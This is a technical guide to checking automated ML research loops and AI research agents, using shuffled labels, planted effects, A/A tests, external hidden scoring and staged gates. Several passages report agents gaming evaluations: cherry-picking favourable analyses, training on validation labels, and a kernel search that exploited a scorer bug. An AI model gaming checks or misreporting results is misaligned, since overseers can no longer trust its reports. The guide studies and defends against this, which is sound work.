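For 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. A correct pipeline will score above 54.7 per cent, which is three standard errors above 50 per cent, only about once in 740 runs. A single run above that level is a good reason to stop and look for a bug.

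The label shuffle has to come before every other step. Suppose a dataset has 200 rows and 1,000 columns of coin flips, and the pipeline picks the column that best matches the labels before it splits the data. An average column matches 100 of the shuffled labels, but the best of 1,000 will match (or contradict) about 124. The pattern holds in the test rows too, so the model scores about 62 per cent on shuffled labels. A pipeline that picked the column from the training rows alone would average 50 per cent.

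If the test set has only 100 of those rows, the standard error is 5 points and a score of 62 isn't clearly above chance. Averaging over ten different shuffles cuts the standard error to 1.6 points, which makes the leak obvious. Repetition also exposes smaller faults, such as the scorer that divides by 94 per cent of the rows. It would report about 53.2 per cent on shuffled labels, which looks like luck in one run of 1,000 cases but not as an average of ten runs.

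When one class is rare, AUROC is a better measure than accuracy, and it should be 0.5 on shuffled labels. With m positive and n negative cases, its standard error under shuffling is about √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). For 50 deaths among 10,000 admissions, that is 0.041, so the three-sigma alarm threshold is 0.62.

Shuffling the labels misses leaks that depend on a real link between features and outcomes, such as length of stay in the hospital data, because it breaks that link. It also misses copies of test rows in the training data, because each copy gets its own random label and memorizing one label doesn't help predict the other. A tester can catch these copies by shuffling in groups, so that all copies of a row or all records of a patient get the same random label. A model that recognizes a patient from the training set will then score above chance. Shuffling also misses bugs that stop a model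 from learning, since a broken model scores 50 per cent too.

### Thresholds for the best of many trials

The limit of 54.7 per cent applies to one model tested once. The best of many trials needs a higher limit, which the table gives for independent trials on 1,000 balanced cases with shuffled labels.

| Trials | Average best score | Chance that the best exceeds 54.7% | Limit with the original false-alarm rate |
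|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 1.3% | 55.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 13% | 56.6% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 74% | 57.4% |

Real trials are not independent. Similar models make many of the same predictions, which lowers the best score, while an agent that combines the luckiest earlier candidates can raise it above the value in the table. The reliable way to set the limit is to run the whole search on shuffled labels, with the same budget and rules, and record its best score. If b of B shuffled searches do at least as well as the real search, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). A real search that beats all of 19 shuffled searches has a p-value of 0.05, and one that beats all of 99 has a p-value of 0.01.

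That takes a lot of compute, but even one shuffled search is useful if the loop keeps separate test data. Selection alone may raise the winner's search score to 54 or 55 per cent. Its score on test data that no decision has used should fall back to about 50 per cent, and the original limit of 54.7 per cent applies to that test score. If the test score stays high, information about the test labels has probably reached the search.

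### Testing an agent's conclusions

A negative control can also test how a research agent draws a conclusion from its numbers. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research, 2026) used a negative control this way on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that newer models have since replaced. The study used 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs data from published studies with research questions. The agent wrote and ran its own analysis, then answered the research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

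For each dataset, the agent ran 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled independently. Every run also included one of five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst: irrelevant columns, generic column names, swapped column names, a hint in the prompt that the answer was yes, or a hint that it was no.

The team then applied two checks. The Yes check requires the average answer on the real data to be above 50 by more than chance would explain. The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on real and shuffled data:

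OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the smoothed distributions of the answers. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. A dataset needed an overlap below 0.2 to pass.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
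| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide monkey contests? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
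| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's use of social cues vary by age and culture? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes was not well supported on 6 of the 11 datasets. On five of those six, the agent's average answer was no, which was not necessarily wrong, because if there is no effect, the answers on real data should resemble those on shuffled data. Relying on one run was still risky, since every dataset produced a yes in at least some runs. Only the school data combined an average yes with too much overlap, and it would have passed with a limit of 0.3.

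For eight datasets, five to ten runs gave the same verdict as the full set of runs more than 95 per cent of the time. The school data needed about 50 runs before even half the smaller samples agreed with the full result, and the mortgage data needed about 100 before the verdict was stable.

On shuffled data, the agent usually leaned towards no, but it sometimes gave a confident yes. In one run it found no significant link between having children and having affairs, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but still answered 80, a confident yes. In other runs it tried several analyses and relied on the most favourable one. Checking the code would not catch the first mistake, because the agent misread p-values that the code had already calculated.

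An agent's estimate of how stable a conclusion was proved a poor substitute for repeating the analysis. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a higher answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

The study mainly tested one agent and one kind of shuffling, on published data that the model may have seen in training. Shuffling every column breaks the links between features, which can create implausible rows that an agent might recognize as fake. Shuffling only the outcome avoids this. The agent also ran a separate analysis each time, so the results don't show what would happen in a long search.

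### Planted effects

A loop that never finds anything would pass every negative control, so loops also need to be tested on data that contain a known effect. Rewolinski and colleagues ran a version of this test by fitting a linear model to each dataset and replacing the real outcome with the model's prediction plus random noise. They set the noise so that the explanatory variables accounted for 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the variation in the outcome. At 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the noise is about ten times that of the signal.

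With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. The agent generally gave higher answers when the signal was stronger, except on two datasets where the planted effect was in the opposite direction to the one the question asked about. These results show that the agent responds to a signal, but they don't show whether it can measure one, because no particular answer between 0 and 100 is correct for a 1 per cent effect.

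A machine-learning pipeline can be tested more strictly. After shuffling two balanced classes of labels, a tester can add a column that agrees with the new label in 70 per cent of rows. Nothing else in the data predicts the label, so the best possible model averages 70 per cent accuracy. On 1,000 test cases the standard error is 1.4 points, and the score should be between 65.7 and 74.3. A score near 50 suggests that the pipeline dropped the column or attached labels to the wrong rows. The scorer with the wrong divisor would report about 74.5, just above the range. The lower limit should be somewhat looser, because even a correct model may fit noise in the other columns and score lower.

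To test a comparison between two methods, the tester can damage one of them by a known amount. Reversing a random fraction f of a two-class model's predictions lowers its accuracy, on average, from a to a − (2a − 1)f. For a model with 82 per cent accuracy, reversing one prediction in ten lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. The loop's report should show the undamaged model ahead by about that much.

The planted effect should be about as large as the effects the loop is meant to detect. A loop that finds a 6-point difference may still miss a 1-point one, which could be planted by reversing only 1.6 per cent of predictions. A planted column also tests only the code it passes through, so a column of plain numbers would not reveal a fault in handling dates or images.

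### A/A tests

Websites test changes with A/B tests, which split users at random between the current version and a new one. An A/A test splits users the same way but shows both groups the same version. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call A/A tests the most useful tool they had at Microsoft for finding problems in practical systems, and recommend running them continuously.

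A tester can submit the baseline to a research loop twice, once under its own name and once as the new idea, and let the loop tune, compare and write up both. If both use the same random seed on repeatable hardware, the results must be identical. With different seeds the results will vary, and a correct loop testing at the 5 per cent significance level will report a difference in 5 per cent of tests.

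Twenty A/A tests should therefore produce one false positive on average. The probability of exactly k is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of 20. This gives 36 per cent for none, 38 per cent for one, 19 per cent for two and 6 per cent for three. Four or more occur only 1.6 per cent of the time, which is rare enough to justify an investigation.

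An A/A test can reveal faults such as unequal tuning. If the loop gives the "new idea" 20 attempts and the baseline only one, the best of the 20 will lead by 1.9 standard deviations on average, even though both run the same code.

Counting significant results often misses smaller faults. Suppose the loop adds half a standard deviation to every result in the second arm, and each test has five runs per arm. A single test would detect this about 12 per cent of the time, and 20 tests would produce four or more detections less than a quarter of the time. Pooling the same 20 tests gives 100 runs per arm and an expected z-score of 3.5, so the tester should check the average difference as well as the count.

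An A/A test misses a bug that changes both arms equally, such as a wrong divisor in a shared scorer. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a similar problem in ordinary A/B tests. If a new version crashes a server that both groups share, both groups suffer, so the measured difference may be close to zero. An A/A test also can't find a bug in the new idea's own code, because it never runs that code.

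It can, however, reveal effects left over from earlier experiments. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, used to run successive experiments on the same groups of users. A bug once gave one group a very bad experience, and the group's behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. Any new experiment on those users would have started with a difference between the groups. Kohavi and colleagues solved this by drawing new groups for each experiment and comparing their behaviour over the preceding days, when no change was in place. If the groups already differed with a p-value below 0.2, they drew again. A research loop can have the same problem if one trial leaves cached data or saved weights that the next one loads.

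### Sample-ratio checks and Twyman's law

Online experimenters also check whether each group has as many users as planned. A significant departure is called a sample-ratio mismatch. Detecting one requires the number of users as well as the percentages. In an even split of 10,000 users, the standard deviation of each group's size is 50, so 5,020 users (50.2 per cent) in one group is unremarkable. In an even split of a million, the same percentage is four standard deviations from the plan.

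About 6 per cent of Microsoft's A/B tests had a mismatch, according to the company's paper *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. At LinkedIn, the figure was once about 10 per cent for tests that analysed only users who met some condition. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to such mismatches, points out that both companies had been fixing the causes for years. We therefore can't tell from these figures how common the problem is elsewhere.

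Microsoft's platform withholds the results of any test in which the mismatch has a p-value below 0.0005. It flagged a test on the news site MSN that increased the number of items in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, but only because some users had clicked so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. After the team fixed the filter, the result reversed in favor of the 16-item display.

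A company that runs hundreds of tests every day has to automate these checks without sending staff too many false alarms. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at eBay that uses sequential statistics, which allow repeated checks of the same test as data arrive.

The equivalent check in a research loop is often simpler because the counts are not random. If both methods should have 50 runs on the same 1,000 examples, any other number is a fault. A loop that silently drops failed runs could make an unstable method look good by averaging only the runs that finished. The planned numbers must come from the experiment's design. The agent reported 41 of 41 because it mistakenly took the planned number from the program under test.

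A result can also be suspicious because it is unusually good. Experimenters call this Twyman's law: "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, apply it to a published test in which a new web page appeared to raise sales or sign-ups by 337 per cent. The old page had 3 successes from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75, with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi and his colleagues had worked on tens of thousands of tests at large companies and had never seen a gain anywhere near that size. The test had only a 3 per cent chance of detecting a more realistic gain of 10 per cent. They calculate that even if a third of all ideas worked, a significant result from such a weak test would be false 63 per cent of the time.

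The risk remains in larger tests when few ideas work. About 8 per cent did in Airbnb's search team. At that rate, 80 out of 1,000 ideas would be real improvements, and a test with the usual 80 per cent power would detect 64 of them. Chance would make 23 of the other 920 look like significant improvements, so 26 per cent of the apparent successes would be false. If 10 of the useless ideas also had a bug that produced a convincing gain, the false share would rise to about a third. Repeating the tests would eliminate nearly all of the 23 chance results, but the 10 caused by bugs would remain.

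Kohavi and Longbotham report that extreme results more often come from logging errors, lost or duplicated data, or faulty calculations than from real effects. But a bug can also cause a real change in a metric. When a bug at Bing gave users very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. An A/A test or a sample-ratio check could have passed, because the measurements were correct, but it would have been a mistake to treat the increases as evidence of a better search engine.

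### Reproducing a published baseline

The last kind of known answer comes from earlier research. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, assumes that a team already has a working pipeline with "a reasonable result" before it starts to search. A team can check whether its result is reasonable by reproducing a published baseline. The agents that kept testing ideas against a baseline 95 per cent below its published level would have failed this check immediately.

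Smaller gaps need a significance test. Suppose a paper reports an average accuracy of 82.0 per cent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the loop's own five runs average 81.2 with the same spread. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/5), or 0.32 points. The gap of 0.8 is 2.5 standard errors, slightly more than the 2.3 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with so few runs. A gap of less than about 0.7 points would not be significant, so a bug that lowers the baseline by half a point could go unnoticed, and a new idea that avoids the bug would appear half a point better.

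A reproduction can fail even when the new pipeline is correct. The published score may have been the luckiest of many, or the original code may have had a bug, as in the Chinchilla curve fit. A score well above the published one also needs an explanation, since leakage is a likely cause.

A match doesn't prove that the pipeline is correct either. Running a paper's original code reproduces its bugs along with its results, and the agent that generated its own waveforms matched a published gain because of a leak. An agent that knows the published number can also keep changing settings until its result matches, which may only add a second error that hides the first. It is safer to take the settings from the paper before the first run and leave them unchanged.

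## Scoring outside the agent's control

An agent that writes its own scorer can raise its score without improving the model, by mistake or on purpose. A research loop can prevent this by computing scores with code the agent can't edit and labels it can't read. Meta's AIRA2 system works this way, and an experiment on 30 tasks measured how much this helped. But an external scorer can also have a bug, which then affects every trial.

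### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues call their version Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It has four steps:

1. Before the search, the researchers randomly split the labelled data into 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for search and 10 per cent for selection. Every candidate in every run uses the same split.
2. The agents receive the training labels but not the search or selection labels.
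3. When an agent submits a solution, the coordinating program runs it in a separate container, an isolated software environment, and computes its score. The agent sees only the score on the search data.
4. After the search ends, the candidate with the best score on the selection data wins. Nothing in the loop uses those scores before then.

Scoring every candidate on the same split makes comparisons less noisy. Suppose two models are both 80 per cent accurate and each is scored on 1,000 examples. If the two sets of examples are different, the standard deviation of the difference between the scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.8 percentage points. If they are the same, only examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If those make up 5 per cent of the set, the standard deviation is √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 points. But a candidate that happens to suit the search examples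 will keep its advantage throughout the search, so the last step uses different data.

The protocol has two drawbacks. AIRA2 submits the winner without retraining it on the held-out 20 per cent, while the rival agents in the comparison could train on all the labelled data. Someone must also prepare the splits for each new task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents to take over that job, but an agent that makes the splits could introduce a leak.

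### The ablation

The team measured the protocol's effect with an ablation, removing the protocol and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Without it, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The team tested both versions on 30 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, using the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs.

The main measure was percentile rank, the agent's simulated position on the competition's leaderboard:

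P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank, so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0.

| Search time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The text gives smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The medal rates for the version without the protocol are consistent with 101 runs, although three runs on each of 30 tasks would make 90. Some tasks may therefore have counted more than others in the average, which might explain why the table and text differ. The standard errors in the table are about 4 points, so the gain at 72 hours is clear with either figure.

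Without the protocol, the search appears to have stopped improving rather than got worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that performance degrades over time, but between 24 and 72 hours it fell by only half a point, and the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the difference between the two versions was also present after three hours, so a slow decline over a long search can't be the main explanation.

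### Luck, bugs or gaming

Earlier studies found that agents' test performance fell during long searches and attributed the drop to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that inconsistent evaluation caused it. If their agents had been overfitting to the search data, the test score of the candidate with the best search score should have fallen as the search continued. With the protocol in place, that test score kept improving. Choosing the winner by search score also worked almost as well as choosing it by selection score.

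This is good evidence that the agents didn't overfit to the hidden search data. It is weaker evidence about the earlier systems, because agents that do their own validation can read the validation labels. The ablation also removed several protections at once:

| Part of the protocol | Luck | Bugs | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same split for every candidate | Removes lucky splits | Removes faulty splits made by agents | Stops agents picking an easy split |
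| Scoring in a separate container | No effect | Removes bugs in the agents' scorers | Stops agents inventing scores |
| Hidden labels | Limits fitting to chance patterns | Stops accidental training on held-out labels | Stops deliberate training on them |
| Separate selection data | Reduces the advantage of a lucky search score | No effect | No effect |

The team tested only the last part separately, and it made little difference. Each of the other three could account for much of the gain. Bugs could plausibly explain the early gap, since the paper mentions that faulty code for reading agents' output often led to missing or wrong scores, and such errors can occur from the first trial.

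Rescoring the old candidates would help separate the causes. Given the same predictions, an external scorer will produce a different number if a bug made the self-reported score wrong, and the same number if the score was only lucky. Where the two scores differ, somebody could read the agent's code to judge whether it contains a mistake or a trick.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested for overfitting by running agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets. In the first experiment, an agent could learn about the validation data only by submitting a model and receiving its score. After up to several hundred trials, validation scores remained close to scores on fresh data on all eight datasets.

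In the second experiment, agents could read the validation examples, and the prompt told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". Of 102 saved models that had set a new best validation score, 38 scored more than 10 per cent better on validation than on fresh data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. So agents can overfit in the strict sense when they have the labels, and the AIRA2 ablation doesn't rule this out for earlier systems. But access to the labels may do less harm in other settings, because the second experiment also used a more aggressive prompt and, on several tasks, smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels.

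Bertran and colleagues then restricted the feedback further, telling the agent only whether each model had beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well on all eight datasets. This kind of feedback also limits how far luck can inflate a score. With n validation examples and at most T submissions, the accuracy measured at the j-th improvement differs from the true accuracy by no more than

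εⱼ = √(ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / 2n)

except with probability δⱼ. Nⱼ is the number of possible feedback histories up to that improvement, C(T − 1, j − 1). With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, at 95 per cent confidence for all seven together. This guarantee assumes that the scorer is correct.

### When the answers are public

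Hiding the labels doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks drawn from machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11. They audited the solution code by hand and judged only six of the 11 results clean. The other five relied on outside copies of the evaluation data, or on pretrained models that had probably learned from that data or from very similar tasks.

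Of the six clean results, four were for predicting molecular properties and one was for forecasting ride-share data. The agent trained its models for these five from scratch. For the sixth, a pronoun-resolution task, it adapted a pretrained language model. The paper classifies this sixth result as clean, which contradicts its statement that every record-beating language task raised at least one concern.

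Cutting off internet access would prevent an agent from downloading answers, but it wouldn't remove answers a pretrained model learned in training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on tasks where the model's training data might overlap with the validation set. They also suggest using data collected after the agent's own language model was trained. Either precaution limits the research a loop can do, since much current work starts from pretrained models.

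### Sakana's kernel speed-ups

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI had a problem with the scorer in its system for writing CUDA kernels, small programs that perform a neural network's calculations on Nvidia GPUs. In this system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models proposed kernels to replace standard PyTorch operations. The evaluation code compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. The system then showed the models some of the correct kernels as examples for the next round.

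On 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, the system's best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. A few kernels appeared to be more than 50 times faster. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations in its announcement.

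A Twitter user then tested the kernels and helped find a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana's revised paper reports the problem in "a small percentage of cases", while its public statement mentions "a number of cases" and adds that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized and promised to revise its results.

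*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a kernel can pass without doing any work. The evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory where a correct answer is already stored.

The flaw in Sakana's evaluation code was an ordinary bug. Sakana described its system as cheating, but a search can find such a bug without any intention to cheat. A kernel that does nothing is faster than any kernel that does the work, so if it passes the correctness check, the search will keep it and may use it as an example for later proposals.

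A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding flawed tasks lowered the average to 1.49 times. The paper lists 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed. These averages don't directly correct the February results, which were medians from an older system.

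Many of the flaws were in the tasks, not in the code that checked the answers. In one task, a kernel ran 51 times faster than PyTorch because the PyTorch version multiplied matrices in a wasteful way. In another, the last steps produced the same number for any input, so a kernel could return that constant and appear 124 times faster. In an ordinary average over 200 tasks, that one kernel would add 0.6 to the speed-up. Both kernels gave correct answers, so a better correctness check would not have rejected them. Testing whether the output changed with the input would have exposed the flaw in the second task.

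The new benchmark tests each kernel with several kinds of input and measures its speed in more than one way. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch on this benchmark when computing a network's output. Some of the best kernels for simple operations lost part of their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used.

The errors also affect people who reuse the results. Sakana released about 30,000 kernels and marked 17,481 of them correct. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used this archive for comparison on 59 problems, but first reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct for each problem. It rejected any kernel that gamed the test or only called existing PyTorch functions, then moved on to the next fastest.

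### A second scorer

A loop's operators can look for bugs in a scorer by writing a second one and running both on the same predictions. The loop first saves each candidate's predictions with an identifier for every row. Somebody who hasn't seen the first scorer writes another from the metric's definition, preferably in plain arithmetic. Nothing needs retraining, so the two results should match apart from rounding. A larger difference means at least one scorer is wrong. For the three sample predictions in the log-loss case, a correct second scorer would have returned 1.20, not 0.0.

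Comparing two scorers is less useful if both are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time, so the second scorer will catch at least 95 per cent of the first one's errors. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, both will be wrong in the same way at least 2 per cent of the time, and the second scorer will catch only about 60 per cent of the first one's errors.

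Two scorers can make the same error because they share a library. For example, scikit-learn's `log_loss` requires probability columns in alphabetical order of their labels. Suppose a pipeline outputs 0.7 for a win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.1 for a loss, in that order. The function treats them as draw, loss and win. If the result is a win, it uses 0.1 and returns 2.30 instead of the correct 0.36. Two scorers that pass the same columns to this function will return the same wrong value, while one that looks up each probability by its label will return 0.36.

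Two programmers can also misread the task in the same way. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 of 90 examples in one class and 2 of 10 in another. Its overall accuracy is 82 per cent, but the average of its accuracies on the two classes is 54 per cent. If whoever set the task wrote "average accuracy" and meant the second figure, both programmers may calculate the first. Two copies of the same language model, given the same description, are especially likely to make the same mistake. An example worked out by hand by the person who set the task would reveal the misunderstanding.

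The expected answers may be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for studying how agents game programming tests, found test cases that contradict the written problem. In some, the expected answer includes a zero although the problem asks for positive integers. Two scorers that use the same expected answers would both reject a correct solution.

Even two correct scorers can check only the outputs they receive. If a kernel does nothing and the evaluation code saves a correct answer left in memory as the kernel's output, both scorers will accept it. Catching this fault requires rerunning the kernel in a fresh process, on new inputs, with no correct answer in memory that the kernel can reach.

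## The order of checks before, during and after an automated search

A gate is a check that must pass before a research loop may start, continue or report. Gates that take little time and compute should come first, so that most failures waste little of either. Each part of a pipeline also needs its own test before other tests rely on it. For example, a score on shuffled labels means little until the scorer has passed its own test.

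The compute requirements below assume a sweep of 500 trials, each taking one hour on one GPU. These and the thresholds are working values that a team would adjust to its own project.

### Before the search

| Gate | Input | Pass rule | Cost | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and splits | Raw tables, split files, and the time at which each column's value becomes known | No shared rows or people across splits, no training rows later than test rows, no columns from after the prediction | Minutes of CPU time, plus labelling the columns | Repair the data and rebuild every split |
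| Model | The model, its optimizer and one batch | No failures in the one-batch checks | Seconds | Repair the code and repeat |
| Scorer | A hand-worked example and some saved predictions | Exact score on the example, same score after reordering, worse score after shuffling | Seconds | Repair the scorer |
| Baseline | Published settings, unchanged | Average of five runs agrees with the published score | 5 GPU-hours | Find the difference before testing any idea |
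| Known answers | Three runs on shuffled labels and two with a planted effect | Chance-level scores on shuffled labels, planted effect found at its true size | 5 GPU-hours | Trace the fault stage by stage |

Together these gates take about 10 GPU-hours, or 2 per cent of the sweep. A hyperparameter optimizer needs to pass them only once, but a research agent's loop has to repeat the model gate in every trial, and the data gate too if the agent can change the preprocessing. Gwardys's one-batch checks take a median of one second, so 500 repeats would add about eight minutes.

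*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly longer model gate used at LinkedIn. Before an agent-written model gets several GPUs, the system trains it for 30 steps on one. It checks that gradients reach the weights, that the loss falls (a small fall can be enough), and that the outputs are not nearly constant. It also looks for an unusually low first loss, which a leaked label could cause. The result feeds into an overall score for converted models, but the team has not tested how well that score predicts the outcome of full training.

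### During the search

| Gate | Input | Pass rule | Cost | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training invariants | Records from each trial | Weights change, copies on different GPUs agree, all values are finite | Up to 2 per cent more time, or 10 GPU-hours | Stop the trial and log a failure, not a low score |
| Score alarms | Each new score and all earlier ones | Score is possible, and at most four run-to-run standard deviations above the previous best | Almost nothing | Freeze the candidate until someone inspects it |
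| Response to settings | Short runs with the same seed and one setting changed | Logged settings match the proposed ones, and each change alters the weights | 0.6 GPU-hours, every 50 trials | Stop the search and discard all trials since the last pass |

An alarm about one trial should not stop the whole search. If healthy trials trigger false alarms 1 per cent of the time, 500 of them will produce five on average, and a search that stopped at any alarm would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing. Freezing the candidate instead lets the search continue without building on it. A real breakthrough would set off the same alarm, so someone should inspect the candidate before rejecting it. A bug that adds only half a point will not trigger the alarm.

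The loop should also count failed trials. According to Google's tuning guide, if a large share of trials crash or diverge, the training code may have a bug, and a rising training loss usually indicates one. Dropping failed trials from the record hides both signs.

The response gate uses six short runs of a tenth of a GPU-hour each. Two are identical, to measure how much the weights differ through rounding alone, and the other four each change one setting. The gate needs repeating because software outside the loop can change a setting partway through the search.

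An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a developer who left an agent to run 40 five-minute experiments overnight. Whenever the agent saved the training script, a linter, a program that tidies source code, changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent checked its changes in Git, the version-control system, but didn't check the file that ran. Experiments 30 to 38 produced no improvement, and the developer found the cause only by reading the logs. The developer puts the loss at four hours of compute, although 40 five-minute experiments take only 3 hours 20 minutes. Comparing the file with the committed version just before each run would have exposed the change, as would logging the learning rate the optimizer used.

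### After the search

| Gate | Input | Pass rule | Cost | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rerun | The winner's recorded code, a fresh environment and five new seeds | Average still beats the baseline | 5 GPU-hours | Report no gain, and check for leftover files or unrecorded changes |
| Second scorer | The winner's saved predictions | Both scores agree apart from rounding | Seconds | Find the faulty scorer and rescore every trial |
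| Untouched test data | The winner and the baseline | Gain exceeds its margin of error | Minutes | Report the failure, and do not try the runner-up |
| Removing the claimed cause | The winner with only the credited change undone, on the same seeds | Gain disappears | 5 GPU-hours | Withdraw the explanation |

The clean rerun will usually score below the original, because the search selected the winner partly for luck. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of evaluation data can matter. A team at Amazon used an agent to improve a book recommendation system, and measured how often the system's six suggestions included the customer's next purchase. The winning model scored 6.90 per cent on its best date but averaged 6.18 per cent over 11 dates. Against the hand-tuned baseline of 3.79 per cent, the improvement falls from 1.82 times to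 1.63 times. The gain is still large, but the paper's headline uses the higher figure.

LinkedIn's loop compares each winner with the original model on untouched test data, and the winner did better in 28 of 100 production pipelines. Some of those 28 improvements may be due to luck, because Ray and colleagues give no minimum size for an improvement, and a useless change has roughly an even chance of scoring slightly above the baseline on new data. Economists have begun to use the same safeguard. Shin (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added a holdout test and a log of every attempt to an agent that searches for ways to combine forecasts.

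Removing the claimed cause tests whether it produced the gain, since a real, repeatable gain can still come from something other than the change credited in the report. If the winner differs from the baseline in four settings and the report credits one, the test returns only that setting to its baseline value.

### One planted bug in a 500-trial sweep

Suppose a sweep varies the learning rate, dropout, weight decay and batch size. The baseline uses a learning rate of 0.001 and scores 80.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. In a correct pipeline, raising the learning rate to 0.01 would add two points and lowering dropout would add one. To test the gates, somebody plants a bug that makes the sweep send the learning rate under a misspelled name. The training code ignores it and uses its default, 0.001.

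The bug passes every check before the search. The data and the scorer are correct, and the model check passes because the weights change. The baseline runs match the published score because the published learning rate equals the default. Models trained on shuffled labels score at chance, and those trained on data with a planted effect detect it.

The response gate catches the bug. Runs set to learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 finish with the same weights, apart from rounding, and the log shows 0.001 for both. The sweep has used 10.6 GPU-hours and has not yet run a trial, so stopping here saves about 489 of the 500 GPU-hours it would have used.

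Without that gate, the sweep would run to the end. The winner might combine low dropout with a nominal learning rate of 0.03 and score about 82.4, partly by luck. The clean rerun would correctly average 81, the second scorer would correctly give the same result, and the test data would correctly show a one-point gain. If the report attributed that gain to the learning rate, the last gate would catch the mistake, because resetting the learning rate to 0.001 would leave the score at 81. By then the sweep and its gates would have used about 530 GPU-hours.

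A report that credited dropout would pass even the last gate. It might also conclude from 500 trials that the learning rate makes no difference, and the team would miss the larger improvement. The gates after a search mostly test the winner, so they are unlikely to catch a bug that hides a good idea.

A fault like the linter's can also begin during the search. If it started after trial 120, the check after trial 150 would catch it, and the loop would discard 50 trials instead of every trial through the end of the search. In a sweep with no faults, the full set of gates takes about 36 GPU-hours, or 7 per cent of the budget.

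### What a pass is worth

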